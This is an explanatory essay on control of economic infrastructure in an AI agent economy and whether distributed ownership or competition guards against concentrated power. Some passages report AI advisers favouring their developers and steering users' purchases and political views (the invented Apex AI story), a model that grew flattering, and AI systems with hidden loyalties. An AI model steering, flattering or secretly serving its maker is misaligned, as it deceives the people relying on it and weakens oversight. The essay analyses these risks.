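# Control of economic infrastructure in an AI economy, and distributed ownership as a safeguard against concentrated power

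## Economic infrastructure, and what it means to own or control it

Economic infrastructure is the set of shared systems that many businesses and people need in order to produce or trade. Older examples include roads, ports and power grids, and newer ones include computing, payment networks and online marketplaces. The newer systems become more important as people hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that act on someone's behalf, for example by choosing and paying for goods. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) predicts that these agents will form their own economic layer, where they deal with one another too fast for people to supervise.

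If they are right, much of buying, selling and producing will run through fairly few shared systems, and whoever sets the terms on those systems will have power over everyone who depends on them. One proposed safeguard is distributed ownership, in which most of a population holds rights in productive assets. Whether it would work depends on what control and ownership consist of, and people have one without the other more often than everyday speech suggests.

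### One purchase, layer by layer

Suppose an American ChatGPT subscriber asks an agent to buy the week's groceries online. Since November 2026, the agent has been able to pay for the groceries as well as choose them, using a product that OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes as the first wallet to let agents pay without access to the user's card details. The order passes through six layers of infrastructure. Each layer has a controller, meaning whoever can set the terms on which others use it, whether or not they own it.

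**Chips and data centres.** The model behind the agent runs on specialised chips in a data centre. The chip maker and the data-centre operator deal with the AI company rather than the shopper, so an operator that ends a contract, or a government that denies an export licence for the chips, affects all of that company's customers at once. The operator charges the AI company for computing time, and the shopper pays for it through the subscription. The operator can see how much computing the AI company uses, but how much it could learn about the groceries depends on encryption and the contract. It can hardly steer an individual shopper to another supermarket, though when capacity is short it can decide which AI companies get any.

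A model's developer can train it to decline certain purchases, charge for its use, and read the conversation if the privacy terms allow. Steering users through the model is hard to spot. In *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar warns that AI advisers may come to favour the companies that built them, either because someone trained them to or because no one thought about what the training would reward. Tomašev and colleagues point to preliminary studies in which the more capable of two negotiating assistants got the better deal for its user, so a developer that kept its best model for a few customers would shift money towards them without interfering with anyone's order.

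The **agent interface** is the app in which the person gives instructions, and in this purchase OpenAI controls both it and the model. The interface largely determines which shops the agent can find. FBT Gibbons, an American law firm, reported before August 2026 that OpenAI took product listings only from approved partners and could remove products or ban sellers. OpenAI now advises businesses to claim their listing and upload their catalogue, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. OpenAI charges no transaction fee, according to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*, but it can see what the shopper wanted, what she turned down and what she was willing to pay.

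Redirection is easiest here. FBT Gibbons uses the grocery case to show why. An agent with standing instructions to find the lowest price compares several shops, picks one and tells its user afterwards. The chosen shop receives the order without taking part in the search, the comparison or the decision.

**Identity and authorisation.** At this layer the order reaches the rails, the part of the infrastructure that carries transactions. The shop has to decide whether to admit the agent, and someone has to establish that the shopper agreed to the purchase. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports that before each purchase the shopper sees the basket, the price and the card that will be charged, then confirms with a fingerprint, a face scan or a comparable check. OpenAI asks websites to set their firewalls to recognise Web Bot Auth, a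 method for verifying signed requests from bots. A firewall can block the agent, even by accident, and its operator can log which agents visit which shops and could also charge for entry.

Shops can make AI agents use a separate access point. A Polish trade report, *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, describes Walmart's plan to do this. Each agent will have its own profile on the customer's account. The customer can let it spend up to a cap, such as $50 or $200, but Walmart can still ask for further approval for purchases below the cap. Walmart will block agents that break its rules.

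**Payment and settlement.** After the approval, the card network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the real card behind it. Banks later settle the account with the shop. The network could withhold the token, the bank could decline the charge, and the shop's fraud software could reject a legitimate order. Visa binds its tokens to specific agents and uses, so the network judges agents as well as cards. Shops already pay fees on card sales, and Mastercard has told investors that agent purchases create "room for pricing", according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. The network also has data on where customers spend their money, and Fortune reports that an agent on Visa's system can use data about past card purchases if the customer consents. A network can choose the technology that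 everyone else must adopt, as Mastercard does when it backs tokens over one-time virtual card numbers, but it would struggle to move a purchase from one supermarket to another.

The last piece of infrastructure is the marketplace itself. Its operator can charge sellers for a place on it, record what each customer buys, move products up or down the results, and block shopping agents. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported in September that Amazon had barred Muse, an agent made by Meta. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Amazon objected that Meta had not told it Muse would visit, that Muse does not identify itself when it browses, and that it appears to store customers' login details. These security complaints may well be sincere, but Amazon also has a commercial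 interest in the outcome, since it is developing its own agent, Buy for Me, which shops on other merchants' sites.

Courts have not settled how far the law allows such a block. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser assistant shopped on Amazon for its users, and won a temporary ban, which a federal appeals court lifted on 4 August 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, under the anti-hacking statutes, the judges held that the shopper "accessed" Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers only exchanged screenshots and instructions with the shopper's own machine. An agent that contacts the shop's servers directly might fare worse, and the court left claims under contract law open. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court let the ruling stand in September.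 *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that a judge had narrowed Amazon's suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

FBT Gibbons distinguishes outright exclusion of agents from conditional admission and from "forced pathway design", where the operator admits agents only through one approved route. The firm suspects that forced pathway design matters most, because the operator never has to refuse access outright but still determines which kinds of agent can survive.

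Mastercard's chief executive says this trade is in its "early days" and its volumes are not yet significant. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) quotes a survey by the identity company Okta in which only 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. Even at this scale, any one of several companies can stop the order, but none can complete it alone. The power to block is therefore spread quite widely, and it matters much only where the shopper has no other way to get her groceries.

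### Why the ways round disappear

A layer is a chokepoint if its users have no cheap way around it. Whoever controls it can charge a toll, which people pay because avoiding it would cost them more. The toll can't exceed the cost of the alternative without driving users away. If a shop can reach the same customers another way for $2 an order, it will leave an interface that charges $3. Economists have three standard explanations for why alternatives become expensive.

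A *natural monopoly* exists where one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than two could, usually because the fixed cost is large, as with water mains. AI models have some of this character. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for training xAI's Grok 4, which is $4.80 per user if spread over 100 million users. If two developers each spent that much and split the users evenly, the training cost would be $9.60 per user. The second developer's spending is wasteful in the narrow sense that it duplicates the first's, but an extra $4.80 is not much to pay for having a choice, and each request costs money to answer whether there is one company or two. A large fixed cost gives the biggest supplier an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that supplier the whole market.

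*Network effects* make a service more valuable to each user as others join. Shoppers carry a payment card because shops accept it, and shops accept it because shoppers carry it, so a new card company has to attract both shoppers and shops at once.

*Switching costs* are what a user loses by leaving a service, such as an agent that has learned her family's allergies and holds her standing orders. Common technical standards lower these costs, but one company can still control the layer next to an open one. For example, Google's Universal Commerce Protocol is an open standard that lets agents and shops connect without a separate link for each pair, but in Google's own checkout in Canada, customers pay through Google Pay.

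### What an owner owns

Ownership of a company is a bundle of rights, and a contract or a statute can give each of them to someone different. The right to income is a claim on dividends and on the value of the asset. The right to vote covers the choice of directors and, through them, how the company uses what it has. Another right is to sell, or to stop others from selling. The right to be served as a user often belongs to people who own no shares.

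Suppose a company with 1,000 shares owns a toll bridge. Members of a pension scheme receive the dividends on 900 shares, but the scheme's manager votes those shares and so picks the directors who set the toll, even though the manager may have no money invested in the bridge. A member who thinks the toll is too high can complain to the manager, but has no vote and must still pay the toll to drive across. The founding family owns the other 100 shares, and the company's charter forbids any sale to an outsider without the family's consent. Using the bridge gives drivers no stake in the company, but a statute obliges it to carry every car that pays the posted toll.

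Income rights and control rights can be separated in other ways too, such as by giving a founder shares with extra votes. In an AI economy, "the public owns it" can therefore describe very different situations. The public could hold every income right in a payment network and have no influence over who gets cut off from it. People could also be fairly safe without holding any shares, if the law guaranteed them access and someone enforced it.

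### Domination, and what it is not

Distributed ownership is meant to prevent domination, which is the ability of a small group to impose decisions on everyone else, who have no effective way to refuse the decisions or remove the group. People could refuse by using another supplier or going to court, and could remove the group through an election or a shareholder vote that determines the outcome. Because domination is an ability, it exists even when the group behaves well. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers give the example of a slave with a kind master, who is not mistreated but is still not free.

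Domination is different from high profits, market power and wealth inequality. A studio with a hit game can earn a fortune from people who could stop playing tomorrow. Market power, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, comes closer to domination. The owner of the only ferry to an island can overcharge the islanders, but they can elect a council that caps the fare. An heir with a billion dollars in government bonds adds to wealth inequality but cannot tell the neighbours what to do. Each of these can help a group towards domination by providing money to hire lobbyists or buy rivals. Domination can also exist without any of them. A state payment system might charge nothing and make no one rich, yet cut off anyone who criticised the ministry.

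Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours defines extreme power concentration as a situation in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. This is wider than domination of one country, and she says that seizing a single institution would not amount to it. She grants that most people might still live better than today's richest do, but, as under a kindly master, this would depend on those in power choosing to allow it.

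The world is a long way from that point. By Hadshar's figures, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies (almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections), no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. The country figure depends on the method, since the United States earns about a quarter or slightly more at market exchange rates, but well under a quarter at purchasing power parity. Her company example is Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion is about 0.6% of a world GDP of $110 trillion. This overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes payments to suppliers, while GDP counts only the value each firm adds.

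Shares of income are a weak guide to control of infrastructure, because a company can be small in the national accounts and still be very hard to avoid. Visa, for example, reports that its network handles more than 300 billion transactions a year, yet its revenue is less than a tenth of Walmart's.

People hold four views about what follows from this. Some think that a small group could come to dominate a society by controlling the layers that everyone's agents have to use. Others expect competition to keep control divided among several companies, as it is at most layers today. A third group takes the danger seriously and would respond by spreading ownership, either through universal basic capital, which gives every citizen personally held shares or other productive assets, or through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns may go to citizens or to public services.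 Their critics reply that a dividend gives nobody a say over the terms of using the infrastructure. They would rather limit what a controller may do, for example through an open-access rule, a legal duty to serve everyone on equal terms. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether control of infrastructure has ever become control of a society, whether shareholders control what they own, whether broad ownership lasts once people are free to sell, and whether infrastructure stays open when its users or the public own it.

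## The case that a small group could dominate through infrastructure

People who fear domination through infrastructure describe a process that starts with an ordinary business advantage. A company controls a layer of infrastructure that everyone's agents need, and users accept its terms because leaving would be worse for them. The company then uses their money and dependence to gain influence over the government, until neither courts nor elections can remove it. Most writing on the later steps concerns AI labour in general rather than payments or marketplaces, but AI labour runs on chips, data centres and models, so whoever controls those layers also has some control over AI labour.

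### What a controller can do to its users

As in the grocery example, a controller can exclude users, charge them tolls, observe what they do and steer their agents elsewhere. It can also extend its control into the next layer. For example, if a furniture maker's customers all shop through agents, and one company runs the rails those agents use, that company could open its own furniture marketplace and charge less for orders placed there.

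These powers are more useful together. Once the company can see what each seller earns, it can charge each one nearly as much as that seller can bear, whereas a single high rate would drive the poorest away. Steering can have the same effect as exclusion with less risk of a lawsuit, because a workshop that drops from first place to fortieth has no refusal to challenge. Extension takes longer to benefit the company, but it can remove the alternatives that kept the toll down.

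In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) explain why businesses join a central hub. If 1,000 businesses all deal with one another directly, they need 999,000 links, counting each direction separately. With a hub, they need only 1,000. But the hub can punish a business by cutting it off from the whole network, while the business can only withhold its own goods.

Observation may become more valuable as AI improves. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) point out that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and the people who produce it earn little. A company that can gather and process information on a large scale can still profit, partly by keeping some of it private. They argue that any two such companies are worth more combined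 than apart, so concentration has no natural limit and could end in a "capital singularity", where very few actors, or even one, hold financial, informational and market power. The claim that combining always adds value is the doubtful part of the argument, because large companies also become slow and hard to manage.

### How large a toll can get

Suppose people and businesses in an economy spend $30 trillion a year, and 60% of it, or $18 trillion, passes through infrastructure controlled by one group. A 2% fee on that spending would bring the group $360 billion a year, about half of Walmart's revenue.

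Now suppose that bypassing the rails would cost users 5% of each purchase. The controller could then charge a toll of at most just under 5%, which would yield close to $900 billion.

These numbers are invented, and real users would differ in how high a toll they would accept. A supermarket chain that could build its own payment link for 1% of sales won't pay 2% for long, while a market trader might have no alternative even at 10%. Unless the controller can charge them different rates, it can't impose a high toll on the trader without losing the supermarket.

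The cost of the best alternative also limits the controller's other powers. If the controller orders sellers to drop a product or hand over their customer lists, the sellers will obey only while that costs them less than leaving. This makes market share a poor measure of power. A company with 20% of the market may have a stronger hold over its users than one with 60%, if its users can't leave and the larger company's users could leave at a cost of half a percent. The controller also has a strong motive to make the alternatives worse. In this example, raising the cost of bypassing its infrastructure from 5% to 10% would be worth up to another $900 billion a year.

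Competition protects users as a whole better than it protects an individual. If every payment company relies on the same blacklist, a person on the list has no alternative, however hard the companies compete for everyone else's business.

### Why a centre could run more of the economy

Earlier monopolies were limited by how little their central managers knew about local conditions. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the knowledge that matters is scattered among people on the spot, such as a haulier who knows which lorry is travelling half empty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this obstacle by turning local knowledge into data that a company can move and copy, and by letting one decision-maker take in far more data at once.

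The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so each party decides for itself how much effort to invest, for example in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. People invest more when they expect to keep more of the gain. How much they keep depends on who owns the cafés, because a manager who owns her café can threaten to carry on alone. The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join.

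Two numbers then matter. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of her productivity with headquarters that she could achieve alone, from 0 to 1. The manager's incentive includes a term worth λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and terms worth 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Headquarters' own incentives are at least as strong when it is the owner. Central ownership therefore produces more in total whenever

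λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager working alone could achieve a fifth of her productivity, central ownership does better than distributed ownership once coordination multiplies her productivity by more than 1.6. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also do better below that threshold.

In the world Hayek described, headquarters can buy a café but not its manager's knowledge, without which the café is worthless. Local ownership is then always better, because headquarters gains nothing from owning the buildings and the managers lose their reason to invest. Once AI lets headquarters own the knowledge too, the inequality above applies again.

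The second part of the argument concerns how much headquarters can process. With N similar cafés, of which headquarters can handle only K, central ownership wins if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is still a fifth. If headquarters can handle 20 of them, coordination has to multiply productivity about sixfold to meet the condition. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, coordination only has to multiply productivity by just over 1.2.

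Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that firms will grow larger on average, that fewer firms will dominate each industry and that local managers will make fewer decisions. They find early signs of all three. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers began choosing what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Across the private sector, the market share of an industry's four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown, mainly in sales rather than staff.

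This fits the theory, but the evidence concerns older information technology, and other changes over the same decades, such as cheap imports, also helped big chains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They also discuss what could keep decisions local. People still read faces and handle rare cases with little data better than machines do, some decisions have to happen faster than a signal can travel to the centre and back, and the law can block mergers or require a licensed human. They expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, but say local decisions may work better during a turbulent transition.

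The model also assumes that the parties choose the ownership arrangement together to maximise total value. It therefore shows when centralisation is efficient, but not when it would let a small group dominate. A controller acting in its own interest might centralise even when doing so is inefficient, and efficient centralised control might still be accountable to courts and voters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that the political danger depends less on centralisation than on whether anyone can hold those in control to account.

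### Work without people who can refuse

Large organisations have always needed many people to cooperate. As 80,000 Hours notes, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Leaders have to persuade their workers that the work is at least acceptable. A payment company that wanted to cut off a minister's critics would need engineers and clerks to do it, and some of them might resign or call a journalist. If AI systems do the work, a few executives may be able to cut off the critics without those employees.

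*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how a company might replace its employees with AI. It first stops hiring for entry-level jobs because AI does them more cheaply, and its junior ranks shrink as people leave or are promoted. Later, often after a recession or a bad quarter, it lays off the remaining junior staff, and then managers, as each generation of AI takes over more complex work. In the last stage, some boards find that their companies do best with no human employees. Drago and Laine call that stage their most speculative, and they expect regulation, unions and cautious investors to slow the process.

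Automation would also take away the power to strike, which depends on employers needing labour rather than on anyone's conscience. Hadshar argues in the 80,000 Hours article that if machines do all economic and military work, people will have no labour to withhold and no force to match the regime's.

However, an automated workforce would not necessarily obey every order. Hadshar recommends training AI systems to follow the law, and a payment system trained that way could refuse an illegal order, as a clerk might. She also points out that people may hesitate to seize power with an AI system if they doubt it will pursue their goals. Whether automation removes refusal therefore depends on who trains the systems and whether outsiders can check what they were trained to do. Among other checks, she proposes inspecting the systems for hidden loyalties.

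### From market power to political power

Hadshar's economic route begins with government revenue. Democratic governments are supposed to serve their citizens, and they also have a selfish reason to do so, because healthy and contented people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies supplied the great majority of public revenue, that selfish reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but events could move so fast between them that voters would have little influence.

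She illustrates this with a story about an invented company, Apex AI. The US government merges all American AI development under a council, where Apex holds three of nine seats and supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival control of 60% of the computing used for American AI. The council's economic models then predict economic collapse and a Chinese lead. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, mostly built by the same two companies, and are told that the merger serves the national interest. The proposal fails, and Apex wins without threatening anyone. Its power to steer politics, like the power to steer shopping, comes from supplying the systems through which everyone else forms an opinion.

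Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three less dramatic links between economic and political concentration. Large companies can afford more lobbying, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research in which American policy followed the preferences of elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. Companies whose AI systems search, summarise and select the news become gatekeepers of public debate. Over a longer period, if education does less to raise people's earnings, they may invest less in it. That may weaken democracy, since educated people participate more.

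A company or country might also try to outgrow everyone else. Hadshar estimates that the world spends about half its GDP on human labour, roughly $50 trillion a year, and a monopolist of AI labour could hope to collect much of that. If it then grew faster than the rest of the world for long enough, it would own nearly everything. Suppose two economies start equal, one growing by 20% a year and the other by 5%. After about 35 years, the faster one produces 99% of their combined output. At the same growth rates, a company that started with 1% of world output, more than any company has today, would need about 35 years to draw level with the rest of the world.

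Hadshar's notes list demanding conditions for this. The leader would have to start with more than half of world GDP, give up some of its gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. It would also have to accept the risk that a faction inside it might later do the same to the others. She thinks a well-coordinated actor could still manage it. She also suggests that the leader in AI might claim resources in space before anyone else, though she is unsure that arriving first would give a lasting advantage. Both ideas are much more speculative than the argument about public revenue, and in the first, the rest of the world would have decades to copy the technology.

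### Where the three accounts differ

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar outcome could arise without anyone trying to take power. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI replaces that labour, households lose their main source of income and with it their influence over what businesses produce.

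States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, and they would have less reason to do so if AI filled those roles. People also could not easily use the state to protect their place in the economy, because the companies that profited from replacing them would spend some of that profit on changing policy and public opinion.

In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their say over the economy's direction. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. In either version, much of the power may pass to AI systems, because they would work too fast and on too large a scale for any human to supervise.

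Drago and Laine put more weight on the incentives of powerful people. Their "intelligence curse" is named after the resource curse, in which some governments that live off oil or minerals tend to neglect their citizens. They argue that if AI became the source of wealth, states and companies would lose their reason to invest in ordinary people. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of their series, uses "capital" to mean factories and data centres as well as money. It is concerned less with inequality between people than with whether people as a whole still matter to those who run things.

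Of these accounts, only Hadshar's requires a small group of humans to end up in charge. It includes sudden and deliberate seizures of power and excludes futures in which no human holds power. On her account, splitting a dominant company into five rivals should help, since no single group could then impose its decisions. The account by Kulveit and colleagues gives less reason for hope, because each of the five would still have to replace its workers with AI or lose to the others. Drago and Laine want to keep people economically useful, which a dividend alone would not do. They propose building AI that assists workers, later giving each person control of their own AI systems, and making institutions more democratic.

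*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption. Much of the argument depends on this assumption. If AI stopped short of replacing most workers, governments would still need taxes from wages, and employees could still refuse orders. Control of infrastructure would then be an ordinary monopoly problem, which can be serious but leaves most people with their jobs and bargaining power.

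### How experts rank the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the following five years.

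"Power centralization" scored 3.47 out of 5 for expected severity, fourth of the 24 and 0.02 behind the top three. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual (confidence interval about 12% to 25%). Their average estimate was 11% if practical, cost-effective countermeasures were taken. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included this one, second only to the 26.8% who included weapons and cyberattacks.

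The study shows that the worry is common among people who work on AI risk, but it doesn't estimate the probability of domination. Its definition of the risk covers unequal sharing of benefits as well as concentrated power. It classed a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, along with a million deaths or a worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert who counted a toll as a financial loss could therefore rate the $360 billion example as catastrophic even if elections still worked everywhere.

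The panel may also overestimate the risks. Some participants nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about risks with no historical frequency to go by, including this one.

### The weakest step

The argument is weakest where it claims that a company's economic hold would put it beyond the reach of the state. A government that gets most of its revenue from five AI companies has reason to please them, but it gets that revenue by taxing them, so they still obey it. It can cap what they charge, order them to serve a customer or take over their infrastructure. Data centres are large buildings, so the companies can't quickly move them abroad. People who have lost their jobs to AI can still vote, and their grievance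 gives them a reason to. Hadshar accepts that existing institutions might be enough to keep power spread out, because today's politicians, journalists and voters would all fight to keep what they have. Historical cases could show whether a company has ever overcome that kind of resistance by controlling infrastructure.

Those who think it could happen reply that people can resist only if they notice what is happening and agree on a response. That is harder when they rely on the controller's AI for advice and events move faster than parliaments can act. They can also argue that the state itself may come to depend on the company. A government that collects its taxes, pays its pensions and runs its army on a company's systems could lose access to them if it acts against the company. If switching suppliers would take three years rather than a week, the government may decide to negotiate instead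 of enforcing the law.

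## The case that competition will keep control divided

A company can bully its customers or a government only if they would struggle to replace it. Some people expect AI companies to stay easy to replace, because rivals copy each advance within months and sell it for less. If they are right, competition will keep control divided without any need to give citizens shares or set up a public fund, and governments can tax the gains as they tax any other income.

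This view holds that several companies compete at each layer and that users can leave any one of them, but the first claim doesn't guarantee the second. Four banks may compete for every new borrower in a town, but a family that would owe its bank a $9,000 penalty for repaying early can't easily move to another. Users can sometimes leave even without a rival to switch to. A village's only baker, for example, can't charge much if most households can bake their own bread. The number of competitors, like market share, is therefore only indirect evidence of a controller's power.

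### Why AI models may not become a monopoly

Goldstein and Salib (2026) make this case in detail in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* for general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude, but they do not cover chips or cloud computing. They are replying mainly to Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), who say in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that one or a few companies dominate parts of the AI supply chain and that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly.

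Goldstein and Salib start with today's AI market, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the world's best model in the past few years. Prices have fallen while quality has risen. OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens (short pieces of text) and $1.25 for GPT-5, a more capable successor released in August 2025. Newcomers OpenAI and Anthropic also moved ahead of Google, even though Google in 2017 had the money, the data centres and the newly invented design behind today's language models.

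They then argue that training costs are low compared with the size of the market, which is what matters for a natural monopoly. By their rough figures, training GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion and answering users' requests about $5 billion, while OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. Training would take about 8% of that revenue. This looks affordable for OpenAI, but a newcomer would start without its 900 million users. A company with a tenth of OpenAI's revenue would have to spend more than three-quarters of it on the same training run.

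Goldstein and Salib answer that a newcomer doesn't need the same training run, because following a leader costs much less than leading. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years and less than $16 million in four. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was far better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's method without paying for the research again.

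Followers also benefit because each further improvement in a model's ability takes a much larger increase in computing than the one before. Suppose a model makes a tenth fewer errors each time its developer multiplies the computing by ten. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing would then make about 11% more errors, for roughly a tenth of the training cost. Many customers would accept the extra errors in return for a large discount, but some wouldn't, particularly if their agents had to negotiate against agents running on the better model.

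If followers keep catching up, a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that its model can do and no open-weight model can. (The developer of an open-weight model publishes it for anyone to download and run.) Those tasks change every few months.

Goldstein and Salib next answer an objection about network effects. A popular model collects more data from its users, which could make it better and so attract still more users. They say that user data now matters little, because developers improve models mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the right ones. Developers therefore compete to build good practice problems rather than to gather the most conversations. Learning from users can even make a model worse, as OpenAI discovered when one of its models became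 too flattering. They concede that user data might matter again for practical jobs such as electrical work, which a model might have to learn by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands.

This addresses one kind of network effect, but not the kind that makes shops and shoppers use the same payment card. It also doesn't address switching costs. A household that changed agents would lose what the old agent had learned about it, even if the developer never trained on that data.

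Customers also want different things. One may prefer Claude's manner, another may prefer ChatGPT's skill at maths, and some pay for both. Goldstein and Salib therefore doubt that a single model could serve everyone.

Finally, they argue that some market power does good. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to push them to improve but not so much that they can't profit from a discovery. Even if AI were a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about it for now, because regulating it like a water company would require officials to decide what a good model is when leading researchers disagree about which methods will work.

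Goldstein and Salib apply the same reasoning to ownership. Narechania and Sitaraman favour "cooperative governance", which would distribute an AI company's profits to its users instead of to distant shareholders. Goldstein and Salib point out that the leading companies put all their profits and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors into research, so users would receive either nothing or money that would otherwise pay for better models. They do want the gains from AI to spread widely in the long run, and more public control over these companies' decisions now, but they think taxes and regulation can do both without a new form of ownership.

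Others extend the case beyond models. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust action at this stage, because the big technology companies compete with one another across several layers and with specialists at each one. ICLE's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* argues that after years of investigations, nobody has shown that any AI company has lasting market power. This is a fair point about the past, but a company still spending heavily to win customers has little reason to exploit them yet.

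### Low profits and great power

Goldstein and Salib also describe a possible competitive AI economy in which world GDP reaches $672 trillion by 2045 and four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion. Competition holds their profit margins to about 1%, similar to those of grocery shops, so each makes $100 billion in profit. That is a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profit is today, and most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

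They add that the four companies would still be "immensely powerful". Even a company with a margin of 1% might run the software in most of a country's hospitals, and could close them by switching it off. The hospitals would be safe only if they could move to one of the other three companies before patients came to harm.

The benefit might also go to another layer instead of customers, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge. Suppose a clinic would pay up to $10 to have an AI system write up a patient's visit, and competition has cut the price of the model to $1. If only one company sold the computing that every model needed, it could raise its price until it took most of the remaining $9. Competition between models therefore protects the clinic only if the layers beneath them are competitive too.

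### What happened with electricity

Electricity is an encouraging precedent because its customers gained a great deal from infrastructure they neither owned nor could easily leave. In the United States, Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932, costing investors more than $2 billion, and regional monopolies emerged afterwards. Kshirsagar recounts in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that manufacturers still kept much of the benefit of cheap power. They had previously arranged their machines around the belts of a central steam engine. With a separate motor for each machine, they could arrange the floor to suit the work, which eventually led to the assembly line.

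Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, gives three reasons why the utilities couldn't take these gains. They charged by the kilowatt-hour, they could see how much power a factory used but not what made it profitable, and they didn't know how to run factories. Suppose two factories each buy $50,000 of power a year, and using it saves one $60,000 and the other $1 million. Both pay the same bill, so the second is $950,000 better off after paying it.

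He finds a similar pattern in railways and telecoms. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage, but farmers in Iowa kept much of what they gained from being able to sell grain in Chicago. Telecom companies went bankrupt after 2000, and internet businesses grew by using the fibre those companies had laid.

Much of the protection customers had in the railway and electricity cases came from regulation. An 1887 law required American railways to serve all comers at reasonable rates, though it had little effect for nearly two decades. State commissions capped what utilities could charge, and a 1935 act broke up their remaining combinations. Electricity is therefore good evidence that customers can prosper without owning their infrastructure, but not that competition alone will protect them.

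Kshirsagar also doubts that AI will repeat the pattern. No regulator caps the price of using a model. A cloud company can see which of its customers' AI products are succeeding, and it often sells competing products. A company that hosted its website on Amazon's servers ten years ago still wrote the software that made it distinctive, but a company that builds on someone else's model also relies on that supplier for much of its product's reasoning.

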